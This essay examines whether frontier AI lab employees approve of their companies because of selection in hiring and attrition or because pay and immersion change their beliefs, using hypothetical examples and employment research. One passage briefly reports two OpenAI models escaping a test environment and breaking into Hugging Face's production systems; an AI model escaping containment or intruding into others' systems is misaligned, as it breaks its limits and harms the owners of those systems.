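# Selection effects versus belief change among AI lab employees

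## The claim lab staff make and two explanations for it

Many people who work at the companies building the most capable AI systems say that their employer is good for the world. One explanation is selection, meaning that the people who took and kept these jobs already thought so. Another is belief change, meaning that people arrived with mixed opinions and then changed their minds because of pay, colleagues or things they learned at work. Outsiders deciding how far to trust these employees have reason to care which explanation is right, but it's hard to tell because both predict a workforce that mostly agrees.

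### What "net positive" means

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. A 2025 California law uses a version of this definition. It treats a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the clearest examples of frontier AI companies. People in the field often call these companies labs, though their staff include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

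Such a company is net positive if the world is better, all effects counted, than it would be if the company did not exist. This is hard to judge mainly because nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and there is more than one way to imagine it. Its researchers might have scattered to universities and non-profits, and AI might have advanced a little more slowly. Or its investors, customers and researchers might have gone to a rival less worried about safety, which would have released much the same models at about the same time. Two people can therefore agree about everything Anthropic has done and still disagree about its net effect. One who imagines slower progress can easily conclude that Anthropic does harm, while one who imagines the less careful rival can conclude that it does good.

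The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this comparison publicly in late 2025, between leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and starting a job at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he judged the company "net positive in expectation", partly because he felt worse about the AI landscape when he imagined it without Anthropic. He also noted that the comparison could mislead, because it requires imagining what all of Anthropic's current staff would otherwise be doing, and because attracting safety-minded researchers may be one of the company's downsides.

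"In expectation" means averaging over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A company can therefore be net positive in expectation and still have a serious chance of ending in disaster, which is roughly what Carlsmith believes. He puts a double-digit probability on the technology destroying humanity's future. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with what is known today.

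So the claim is weaker than it sounds, because a company can be net positive just by being less bad than whatever would replace it. Staff can hold this opinion and still be alarmed about the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signing it is consistent with thinking one's own employer is net positive.

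The usual case in favour begins with the technology's benefits, such as advances in medicine and climate science, then adds an argument about who should build it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists what a responsible company can do because it is at the frontier: run safety research on the most advanced systems, test them for danger and warn others credibly, lobby for sensible rules, and set practices that rivals copy. Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks within a year. On this view, commercial success is good because it brings influence. A comment under *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this reasoning to many lab employees: a powerful company can take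 cheap and important safety measures that "the counterfactual company" would not bother with.

The usual argument against these companies is that they speed up a dangerous technology. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at them probably hasten the arrival of systems that could cause a catastrophe, leaving everyone less time to prepare. Each additional serious competitor may also push the others to hurry. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) discusses harms that have already begun, including rising electricity bills near data centres, lawsuits alleging that a chatbot encouraged users to kill themselves, and the power a developer gains over what its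 users read. Nicholas Carlini also works at Anthropic, so some of the criticism of these companies comes from their own staff.

### Why outsiders ask the staff

Outsiders are interested in staff opinion partly because they often can't check the facts themselves. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which stated that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the risks are. After an incident in July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan reported that one of them was an internal research prototype that was more capable than OpenAI's newly released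 model and that the company never meant to release. Before the disclosure, some employees could take that prototype into account when judging OpenAI, but outsiders could not.

The same employees have a large financial stake in their company's success. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, put the staff's combined holdings at about $232 billion at the offering price, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. That average overstates the typical holding, since early hires own far more than recent ones and people who have left own shares too. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which would put the median holding at around $10 million. Most of this wealth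 is still tied to the company. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, with another 35% becoming eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

Carlini told readers that someone who thought language models were definitely net negative would not be working at Anthropic, and that someone who works there gains financially if language models succeed. Carlini asked readers to take both facts into account when reading the rest of the essay. The two facts suggest different explanations for why an employee approves of the company.

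### One employee, told two ways

Ines, a hypothetical engineer, has spent three years at a frontier AI company and owns shares in it. When a friend asks whether she thinks the company is net positive, she sincerely says yes.

In one possible history behind that dinner, Ines read a good deal about AI risk as a student and decided that powerful AI was coming whatever she did, and that it would be better to have careful people at the front. She applied to the company for that reason. A classmate who had read the same material thought the company was reckless and never applied. Another classmate joined when Ines did, came to dislike the company and left within a year. Ines's own opinion has hardly changed since she was a student. Everyone at her lunch table agrees with her because the people who would have disagreed either never joined or have left.

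Another explanation is that Ines changed her mind after she joined. When she got the offer, she told her friend it was a coin toss whether the company did more good than harm, and she took the job because the work was interesting and the pay was extraordinary. Three years later, she no longer thinks it is a coin toss. Her classmates at the company changed their minds in much the same way, and now they agree with her.

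The student who was already convinced is an example of selection, any process that makes a group agree by changing who is in it, without changing anyone's mind. Selection can happen when people decide to apply, when the employer chooses among them, and when people leave. Employers do ask about motives. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic has been asking candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The coin-tosser is an example of belief change, a shift in one person's opinion between first considering the job and some later date.

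She doesn't say what changed her mind. She may have watched the company delay a profitable launch over a safety problem and drawn the conclusion a fair-minded outsider would have drawn from the same facts, which would be evidence-driven change. Or it may have been incentive-driven change, in which her shares, her standing at work and three years of lunches with people who approve of the company would have swayed her whether or not it deserved approval. 80,000 Hours warns prospective employees about this kind of social influence, but grants that colleagues may also change their minds with good arguments. Carlsmith worried before he started that his new workplace might be an echo chamber, but he left open the possibility that he would learn things there that brought him closer to his colleagues' views. That seems right, because a rule of distrusting every change of mind after joining would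 also rule out the informed ones.

Real careers presumably combine these effects. Ines might have leaned towards approval when she applied, then become more approving after a year of good news, and more so once her shares were worth something.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about lab staff tend to conflate three questions: why the group agrees on the claim, why a particular member believes it, and whether it is true.

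Selection can explain why a group agrees, but not why any one member holds the belief. A choir may sing in tune because its auditions turned away everyone who couldn't, but the singers learned to sing somewhere else. Similarly, if selection explains the agreement at Ines's company, her own belief came from whatever she read and thought as a student, and her reasons may have been excellent or poor. In that case it would be wrong to tell her "you only think that because you work there", since she works there because she thinks it. Belief change happens to one person at a time, so it explains the individual's belief directly, and it also explains the group's agreement if it happens to enough people.

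The two explanations affect how much an outsider can learn about the company from its staff's approval, but neither settles whether the company is net positive. Staff could be right that it is even if their salaries influenced them, and someone who reached the same view through careful reasoning before anyone paid her could be mistaken.

### Believing it, saying it, and having no settled view

Ines meant what she said at dinner. Outsiders can't generally assume that lab employees mean what they say, because they only hear what employees say they believe, which may differ from what they actually believe. 80,000 Hours recounts that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreements existed. Of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*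 the following month, four still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names. The only current lab employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

Staff may also talk differently in private. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews frontier researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that almost none of them knew what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, and that they expected few jobs to be left. This is weak evidence of a difference, because Sun spoke to friends and acquaintances as well as strangers and had no matching on-the-record interviews for comparison. Some of the gloomiest opinions are also public, such as the extinction estimate Hubinger gave under his own name.

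Some employees have no settled view to report. Carlsmith called his verdict on Anthropic a "first-pass view", and was less sure than he wanted to be that the company was good on balance. He added that the answer would not decide whether he should work there, since a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. A yes-or-no survey would presumably have counted him as a yes. Carlini's remark is also weaker than it first appears, because many people who are unsure that language models are *definitely* net negative are also unsure that they are net positive. Other staff may never have thought much about the question. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, sorted the company's people into true believers, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and "IPO hopefuls". Someone who came for the share price might well say "net positive"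 anyway if asked.

### How much one "yes" should move an outsider

The standard measure here is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an employee like Ines would say "net positive" with probability 0.9 if the company were net positive and 0.6 if it were not.

Likelihood ratio = 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5
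Odds after hearing her = odds before hearing her × 1.5

An outsider who began at even odds (50%) that the company is net positive moves to odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If Ines would say yes with probability 0.9 whether or not the company is net positive, the ratio is 1, and the outsider stays at 50% however sincere she is. How much her answer should move the outsider therefore depends heavily on how likely she would be to approve of the company if it were doing harm. Both selective hiring and a large shareholding could raise that probability.

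## How joining, hiring and leaving select staff by belief

A company can fill up with people who approve of it because doubters don't apply, because it turns them down, or because they leave. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider combined these into the attraction-selection-attrition model in *The People Make the Place* (1987). In this model, an organisation's goals start with its founder and attract people who like those goals. The organisation then hires applicants who resemble its existing members, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider called only the hiring step "selection", but "screening" is a clearer name for it because applying and leaving are forms of selection too.

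The model predicts that people in an organisation grow more alike over time. Schneider and three colleagues tested this in *Personality and Organizations* (1998), using personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. They found that managers at the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. Adult personality changes slowly, so their workplaces probably hadn't made them alike. Opinions change much more easily, so similar opinions among staff at the same lab would be weaker evidence of selection.

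The evidence on leaving is more modest. Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson pooled earlier studies in *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (2005) and found that employees' fit with their organisation correlated at about −0.35 with intending to quit, but only about −0.14 with actually quitting. Many people who fit poorly apparently consider leaving but stay.

Even mild filters can produce a lopsided workforce, because their effects multiply. Suppose a company's candidate pool (everyone who could realistically have joined) contains 1,000 people, half of whom think the company is net positive. The percentages below are invented.

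| Stage | Approve | Doubt | Share approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Apply (40% of approvers, 10% of doubters) | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Join (20% of approving applicants, 10% of doubting ones) | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Still there two years later (80% of approvers, 60% of doubters) | 32 | 3 | 91% |

Approvers are 4 times as likely as doubters to apply, then twice as likely to get in, then 1.33 times as likely to stay:

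Odds among staff = 1 × 4 × 2 × 1.33 = 10.7 to 1

Nobody in this example changed their mind, but the example leaves out people with no opinion, who matter a good deal at a fast-growing company.

### Who applies

Candidates decide whether to apply or accept an offer mostly on public information and what friends in the industry tell them. An OpenAI employee who comments as leogao wrote under Vojta Kovařík's post *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* that selective hiring is "very real" and that many people worried about extinction from AI refuse to join OpenAI. leogao offered this as a guess, and the effect would be hard to quantify because people who never apply leave no record.

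The same worry led people to join Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and Nolan reports that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. These recruits were presumably much more worried about AI than the average engineer. Unlike equally worried people who stayed away, they were probably confident that Anthropic would handle the technology better than its rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed, and those researchers presumably don't apply to work there.

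Belief is only one reason to apply. In OpenAI's recorded talk *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), its head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, grouped people's reasons for joining under the mission, the culture, the cutting-edge work and the colleagues. Someone who comes for the research may have no opinion on whether OpenAI does more good than harm, but someone who is sure it's harmful would need a very strong other reason to apply. Self-selection therefore probably keeps out firm opponents more reliably than it brings in firm supporters.

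Recruiters can also change a candidate's mind, so hiring can involve both selection and belief change. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls having an offer from Anthropic but leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI. After lunch at Anthropic's office, Vendrov told one of its co-founders that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that they trusted him. Vendrov now thinks the decision to join was made at that moment. A survey on Vendrov's first day might have recorded an existing belief in the company, even if part of it had come from a co-founder only weeks earlier.

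### Whom the companies hire

Interviewers can't observe applicants' beliefs directly, so they must choose using a CV, some test results and whatever the candidate tells them. OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists "alignment with our mission and values" among its criteria and describes all employees as dedicated to building safe AI that benefits everyone. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, asks for "a genuine interest in the mission" in non-technical roles and tells technical candidates to expect questions about what motivates them. According to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), Dario Amodei said shortly before Anthropic listed its shares that cultural fit matters as much as technical skill, and that he prefers team players with small egos who care about the public good.

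This is limited evidence that OpenAI selects staff by belief, because almost anyone can endorse safe AI that benefits humanity. leogao guesses that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't see extinction from AI as a serious concern, and that a majority probably don't take artificial general intelligence (AI that could do roughly whatever a person can) very seriously either. That guess and OpenAI's description of a dedicated workforce could both be right if staff mean quite different things by the mission. Motivation was also only one of about seven qualities that Candela said the company wanted, including curiosity, ownership and humility.

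Every Anthropic candidate goes through a culture interview, which can include a question about the company's stock falling to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic caused the fall itself by giving up its AI ambitions for safety reasons. Others remembered a more general question about trading revenue for safety, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. A user of the anonymous workplace forum Blind described answering honestly that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Vendrov, who joined earlier, remembers a recruiter asking for a pledge to donate two-thirds of the equity and mentioning that all the co-founders had made one.

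The stock question tests whether someone would put safety before money, not whether they think the company is net positive. A critic who believes Anthropic should close tomorrow could answer it perfectly, though they would struggle to explain why they want the job and probably wouldn't be interviewing. If the question works, it also selects people whose opinions are less easily swayed by money, which should limit how much incentives change their beliefs later.

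But candidates can prepare for the interview, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. Those who hope to get rich have a strong incentive to learn the right answer. Some people who only profess the belief probably pass, and the company may reject others who are candid about wanting money. Amodei, the chief executive, has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, so he doesn't seem to think the interview is foolproof.

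More worryingly, screening could leave a company with staff who are sincerely wrong. Kovařík imagines a company weighing a step that has a 10% chance of destroying the world. People's estimates of that chance vary, and if the company hires only those whose estimates are low enough to make the gamble look acceptable, all its employees will honestly and mistakenly support it. This could happen even if the average estimate in the candidate pool were exactly right. The company might also favour people who are shy about speaking up. None of this requires a plan, since an interviewer who thinks they are judging "culture fit" could produce the same result.

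Kovařík presents these as plausible mechanisms and doesn't claim to know how much each one matters. Kovařík also warns that anyone who looks for a hidden filter and finds no sign of it can always suppose that it works more indirectly. One indirect filter seems plausible at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiring managers there increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. An interviewer's views about AI can't much affect how a candidate scores on a coding test. Judgment is harder to score, and interviewers may be quicker to see it in candidates who agree with them.

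### Who leaves

Leaving is usually the employee's own decision, and by then they know things no applicant could. leogao reports that people at OpenAI who care a lot about extinction risk often become very stressed and leave largely for that reason, while others leave because they feel sidelined. Firing seems to be rare. leogao could name only one colleague whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and described the circumstances as complicated.

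In February 2026, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit within about a week, publicly warning about the risks (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over safety in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day it listed its shares. Resignations like Coxon's attract a lot of attention, but a handful of them can't change the mix of opinion among 5,000 people much.

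Fortune (2025) reported that the venture capital firm SignalFire put retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, explained that Anthropic's figure is the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. Anthropic was far smaller when they joined, so the figure isn't a reliable guide to this year's rate.

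Two-year retention rates limit how much departures could have raised the share of recruits who approve. Suppose half of Anthropic's recruits had been doubters and only doubters left. Of every 100 recruits, 80 would remain after two years, and 50 of those, or 63%, would approve. At OpenAI's rate, it would be 50 out of 67, or 75%. Real departures are surely less one-sided. So if these recruits were nearly unanimous after two years, departures can't be the main reason. Most of the agreement would have to come from who applied, who was hired, or who changed their mind. Departures could have a larger effect over a longer period. After two more years at Anthropic's rate, 64 of the original 100 would remain, and up to 78% of them could be approvers.

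Many people leave AI labs for reasons other than doubt about building frontier AI, and a move to a rival lab needn't express any such doubt. SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and at DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Safety-minded engineers may have trusted Anthropic more, but engineers who expected its shares to rise fastest would also have moved there. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced moves to OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

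People who stay also have mixed motives. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*, written with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting, attributes the high rate to belief in the mission and calls mission alignment both a hiring filter and "a retention strategy". That is a flattering explanation from people with an interest in recruitment, and valuable shares would also give staff a reason to stay. Once staff can sell the shares, the money may instead encourage them to leave. leogao thinks highly capable people who care mainly about money tend to quit after a few years to retire or start a company. Their departures would leave a higher proportion of committed believers, even if the leavers had no complaint about their employer.

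Some doubters stay and argue. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described elite researchers leading a rebellion inside their own companies.

Departures can also hide belief change when employees whose views shift in one direction are more likely to leave. For example, ten employees might learn something reassuring about their company and become more positive about it, while ten others learn something alarming and become more negative. If eight of the second group resign, a survey of current staff will find ten people who became more positive and two who became more negative. Experience inside the company will then look like a good reason for confidence, even though it moved equal numbers in each direction.

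### What fast growth does to the mix

Growth offsets some of this by bringing in many people whom nobody has had time to influence or drive out. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* puts the headcount at 1,929 in 2025 and 4,747 in 2026, so at least 59% of the later workforce must be new, even if nobody left in between. The investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate of a median tenure of about nine months, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, is consistent with that, though it isn't company data. SignalFire's 2025 research found that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them, compared with 2.18 for OpenAI and 1.17 for Google, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. The mix of opinion at Anthropic has therefore lately depended much more on who joins than on who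 leaves.

Many new hires may have no strong view on the future of AI. leogao wrote that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and that hiring becomes much harder for a company that insists on believers. leogao also wrote that for most people a job is just a job, and that the average OpenAI employee has no more settled a view on the future of AI than the average Amazon employee has on delivery drones. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found a fast increase in go-to-market roles, in areas such as sales and marketing. Someone who would have been equally happy selling other software probably did not choose the company for its effect on the world.

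Another commenter under Kovařík's post wasn't satisfied with the idea that this is normal. OpenAI used to have many employees with strong opinions about the stakes. If worried people now refuse to join, and worried employees feel sidelined and leave, the commenter thinks the obvious interpretation is that the company filtered against them. The two accounts seem compatible. A company can unintentionally lose its most worried people and replace them with people who rarely think about the question. Its staff would then be less opposed to the company but not much more convinced that it does good, and a yes-or-no survey could easily miss the difference.

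### How selection feeds belief change

Selection also affects whom a newcomer meets. If five people were picked at random from the candidate pool in the table, there would be a 97% chance that at least one doubted the company. If they were picked from a large workforce that was 91% approving, the chance would be about 36%. A new employee there would often hear the case for the company and rarely hear the case against it, and colleagues' opinions can shift a person's own.

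The process can then reinforce itself, because remaining doubters have fewer allies, which makes leaving more attractive, and outsiders who share their doubts see less reason to apply. Candela told prospective applicants that people want to work with like-minded people, which is much the same attraction Schneider described.

Fast growth may interrupt this less than you would expect from the headcount. Kovařík mentions that people may sort themselves into teams by belief, and that teams with different beliefs may not talk to each other much. leogao describes new arrivals at OpenAI clustering into "googletowns" and "amazontowns" with others from their previous employer. A newcomer could therefore join a company with varied opinions and still spend most days on a team that agrees.

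## How pay and immersion can change a belief after joining

In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, one expert writes that people at companies advancing AI "tend to systematically have or develop" the view that alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) will be fairly easy. That wording covers both selection ("have") and belief change ("develop"), but the expert doesn't say how much there is of each. The expert guesses that motivated reasoning and social conformity explain a significant part of this tendency. Thinking alignment is easy makes it a lot easier to conclude that your employer is net positive, though the two beliefs are different. This is one person's impression, and 80,000 Hours asked 22 people for their views and printed the 11 replies it received.

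If people do develop such views, there are several points at which it could happen, and different causes would be at work at each. Take the Ines who joined as a doubter, and who called the company a coin toss when she got the offer. Suppose that six months earlier, before a recruiter first wrote to her, she would have put the chance that it was net positive at only 35%. (All the percentages for Ines are invented.)

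### While she wants the offer

Ines moved from 35% to 50% before the company had paid her anything. She may have moved because she wanted the job. It's uncomfortable to want to work somewhere you think is harmful, and reading the evidence a little more kindly relieves the discomfort. Or recruiters and interviewers may have told her things she didn't know, some of which may have been true and important. If wanting the job was the cause, her opinion of this company should have risen even in weeks when she learned nothing new, while her opinion of similar companies she wasn't pursuing stayed the same.

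Ordinary job seekers warm to their future employer before they choose it. Swider (2012), in *Applicant Attitudes across the Recruitment Process*, surveyed 178 undergraduates eight times during a five-month search for internships. Their attitudes towards the firm whose offer they eventually accepted rose faster than their attitudes towards the firms they turned down. Their views of the firms' image already differed between the two groups at the start, and after just over three weeks, so did their expectations of how well they would fit in.

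The students may just have been learning which firm was better. An experiment in Swider and Steed's *Applicant initial preferences* (2021) is more informative because the researchers controlled the facts. They led each participant to favour one of two invented companies, then presented information about both. Participants judged the information too favourably to the company they already preferred, which made them more likely to choose it even when it was moderately worse. When it was severely worse, the researchers found no significant effect of this bias on the choice.

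That limit may not protect candidates at AI companies much, because two frontier companies can look fairly similar from outside, and nobody can measure their effects on the world well enough to show a candidate that one is severely worse. In *Trying to choose which job you should take?*, Swider told Alsup (2022) that knowing about the bias reduces it only slightly, and advised recruiters to become a candidate's favourite as early as possible.

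Ines might not notice any of this. In *Positive illusions of preference consistency*, Wells and Iyengar (2005) asked 548 students in autumn 2001 to list up to ten features of their ideal job, then asked again in February and May. Of all the features a student named in autumn or May, only 26% on average appeared on both lists. Yet the students leaned towards agreeing that their preferences hadn't changed, and how strongly they agreed had no detectable relation to how much their lists had changed. Some of the turnover must come from students forgetting to list things they cared about, and 44% of the students had dropped out of the study by May. Still, if someone asked Ines today what she thought before the recruiter wrote, she might sincerely remember something much closer to 50%.

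### On accepting it

Signing the contract gives Ines a new reason to approve of the company. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it unpleasant when their actions and beliefs conflict, and often adjust the beliefs. So after a hard choice, they should think better of what they chose and worse of what they gave up. If this happened to Ines, her opinion of the company would jump soon after she signed, even with no news to explain it, and her opinion of the employers she rejected would fall.

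At least two research teams have followed people through real job decisions, and *A Longitudinal Expectancy Analysis of Occupational Choice* (Shumway, 1978) summarises both studies. Victor Vroom (1966) asked graduate students in industrial management to name the three organisations they would most like to work for, rate 15 goals by importance, and rate how far each organisation would help them reach each goal. He scored each organisation by the correlation between the two sets of ratings, so an organisation scored well if it offered most on the goals the student cared about most. 76% of students chose the highest-scoring organisation among those that made them an offer. Vroom repeated the questions just after the choice and, with Edward Deci (1971), after one year and after three and a half years of work.

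Edward Lawler and three colleagues (1975) ran a similar study of applicants to accounting firms, who rated firms from 1 (extremely desirable) to 9 (extremely undesirable). The figures below are for the employer each person chose.

| When asked | Vroom and Deci: score (higher is better) | Lawler and colleagues: rating (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.51 | 2.6 |
| Just after choosing | 0.68 | 1.3 |
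| After one year | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| After three and a half years | 0.42 | not measured |

In both studies, people rated their chosen employer much higher just after the decision than before it, but their ratings later fell. The business students ended up rating their employer lower than they had before choosing it. The accountants still rated theirs somewhat higher than before, and the drop in their ratings after a year was small enough that it could be chance.

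Vroom and Deci attributed the drop to disappointment, because the job fell short of expectations that the decision had inflated. They also found that among people who had changed jobs during the study, those newest to their jobs were the most satisfied (a correlation of −0.63 between time in the job and satisfaction), though there were only 12 such people. The disappointment explanation fits the research that Wanous (1980) reviewed in *The Entry of Newcomers into Organizations*, which covered new managers at AT&T, telephone operators, business students, military recruits and others. Wanous found that newcomers expected too much of almost everything except concrete facts like their starting salary.

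Good news about a firm between the first and second survey could also explain the jump, which weakens it as evidence for dissonance. Someone who hears such news will rate the firm higher and be more likely to choose it, so chosen firms would show a rise even if choosing had no effect on opinions. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a comparison group who heard the same news but had no decision to make.

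Neither study asked whether the employer was good for the world, either. This matters most for the later drop. Ines will learn within weeks whether her manager is good and the hours are bearable, but she won't learn from an ordinary working week whether the company has made a catastrophe more or less likely. If signing the contract inflated her belief that the company is net positive, she'll have less evidence to correct it, so the inflation could plausibly last for years.

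If lab staff do go through a honeymoon like this, a survey at a fast-growing company would include many people still in it. Kedrosky put median tenure at Anthropic at about nine months, which would mean that half the staff had decided to join less than a year earlier.

### Why the first day is a poor starting point

A survey on Ines's first day would have the same problem as one on Vendrov's. If she was at 60% by then, she would look like a mild supporter from the start, even though 25 of those percentage points came while the company was recruiting her.

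Even a survey on the day of the offer might be too late to record a recruit's earlier views. Shumway describes a study by Sheridan, Richards and Slocum (1975), who asked nursing graduates after each job interview over five months whether they could already name the job they would accept. Nearly all of them had privately chosen a job between 1 and 18 weeks before they formally accepted it. How much they valued different features of a job shifted significantly between the start of the search and the private decision, but not between that decision and the acceptance.

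A change of belief before the first day can also affect who joins. Imagine a second candidate who starts at 35%, goes through the same interviews, stays at 35% and declines the offer. The company then employs only the candidate whose belief changed. This is selection for a readiness to be persuaded, but Ines's approval is still the result of belief change. Both explain her answer, since without the change she wouldn't have been there to give it.

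It's unclear how often a change of opinion decides who joins. Wanous reviewed experiments in which employers told candidates about both the drawbacks and the attractions of a job. Candidates lowered their expectations in all five experiments that measured them, but in four of the five that looked at decisions, they were no more likely to turn the job down. Apparently, people's opinions of an employer can change quite a bit without affecting where they go to work. Ines came for the work and the pay, so perhaps she would have joined at 35% too.

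### In the first months among colleagues

Once she starts, Ines spends most of her waking hours with people who think the company does good. She mostly hears their side, and she wants them to like her. If this immersion is changing her mind, her views should move towards those of her own team. Recruits should become more worried on a team of worried safety researchers and more confident on a confident product team. People who keep most of their friends outside the company should change their views less.

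Even a modest drift can matter. Suppose Ines's colleagues put the chance that the company is net positive at 85% on average, and each month her estimate closes 5% of the remaining gap with theirs.

Gap after n months = 25 × 0.95ⁿ percentage points

In the first month, her confidence rises from 60% to about 61%, which nobody would experience as changing their mind. It reaches 71% after a year and 81% after three years.

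Another of the anonymous experts describes a similar process as "value drift". In a hypothetical example that the expert says wouldn't surprise them, someone goes to OpenAI or DeepMind to learn skills, makes friends with AI researchers, comes to appreciate the systems they are building, and ends up agreeing that AI risk is overblown. The worry is that this person might never meet an argument for that conclusion that they would have accepted at the start. The expert advises keeping some friends who worry about AI and continuing to read their work. The expert who wrote "have or develop" favours spending part of a career inside these companies and part outside. Neither expert opposes taking such jobs altogether.

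Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) that one altruist who joins a company of a thousand people will not influence it, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way." Elmore acknowledged leaving out a lot of the evidence for this view. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the idea that people inevitably get corrupted "doesn't match my impression", and asked what had led Elmore to it. Cotton-Barratt's reply also rests on an impression, and friends might not notice if someone's views drifted slowly. But leogao reports that people at OpenAI who care a lot about extinction risk often become stressed and leave. This is hard to reconcile with inevitable corruption, because fewer of them would need to quit if the company reliably changed their views.

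A commenter called Jason, who took no side on whether people should work at the labs, suggested that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. This can't be true of everyone, because any influence one person has is influence someone else receives. Ines could still influence her colleagues more than they influence her. She might well change a few minds on a team of six, but she is much less likely to change the outlook of a company of 5,000, which she is exposed to every day.

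Keeping outside friends may also help less than the experts hoped. Richard Ngo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, has called Anthropic the implicit cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism. Someone whose friends mostly come from that movement may hear much the same opinions outside work as at the office. They may also have been immersed in the company's outlook for years before applying, which makes it even harder to tell when the job began to influence them. Elmore thinks the effect extends to people who never join, because they defer to friends at the labs or want to stay employable there.

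### As her shares build up

Unvested shares put pressure on an employee to keep believing the company is good. The belief itself brings no financial gain, because one employee's opinion can't affect the share price. But an employee who stopped believing it would have to either leave and give up the shares, or stay and think of themselves as someone who takes a fortune for doing harm. Both options become more unpleasant as the fortune grows. Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that people are easier to convince of things they would profit from, although few of those experiments lasted for years or involved millions of dollars.

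If owning shares changes beliefs at Anthropic, then among people who joined at the same time and know much the same things, those with larger holdings should approve of the company more. Approval should also fall at least a little after people sell. But employees usually earn shares gradually, so those with the largest holdings also tend to have spent the longest among colleagues and learned the most about the company. People who believe in the company may also be slower to sell, in which case their belief would be causing them to hold more shares.

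Promising to give the money away, as Vendrov's recruiter suggested, probably removes only part of the pressure. Someone who has pledged two-thirds of their shares has less personal luxury at stake, but they may care deeply about the charities that would get the money and may find it even harder to decide they should give it up. Jason suggested living well below a lab salary, so that a person who comes to doubt the company can afford to leave.

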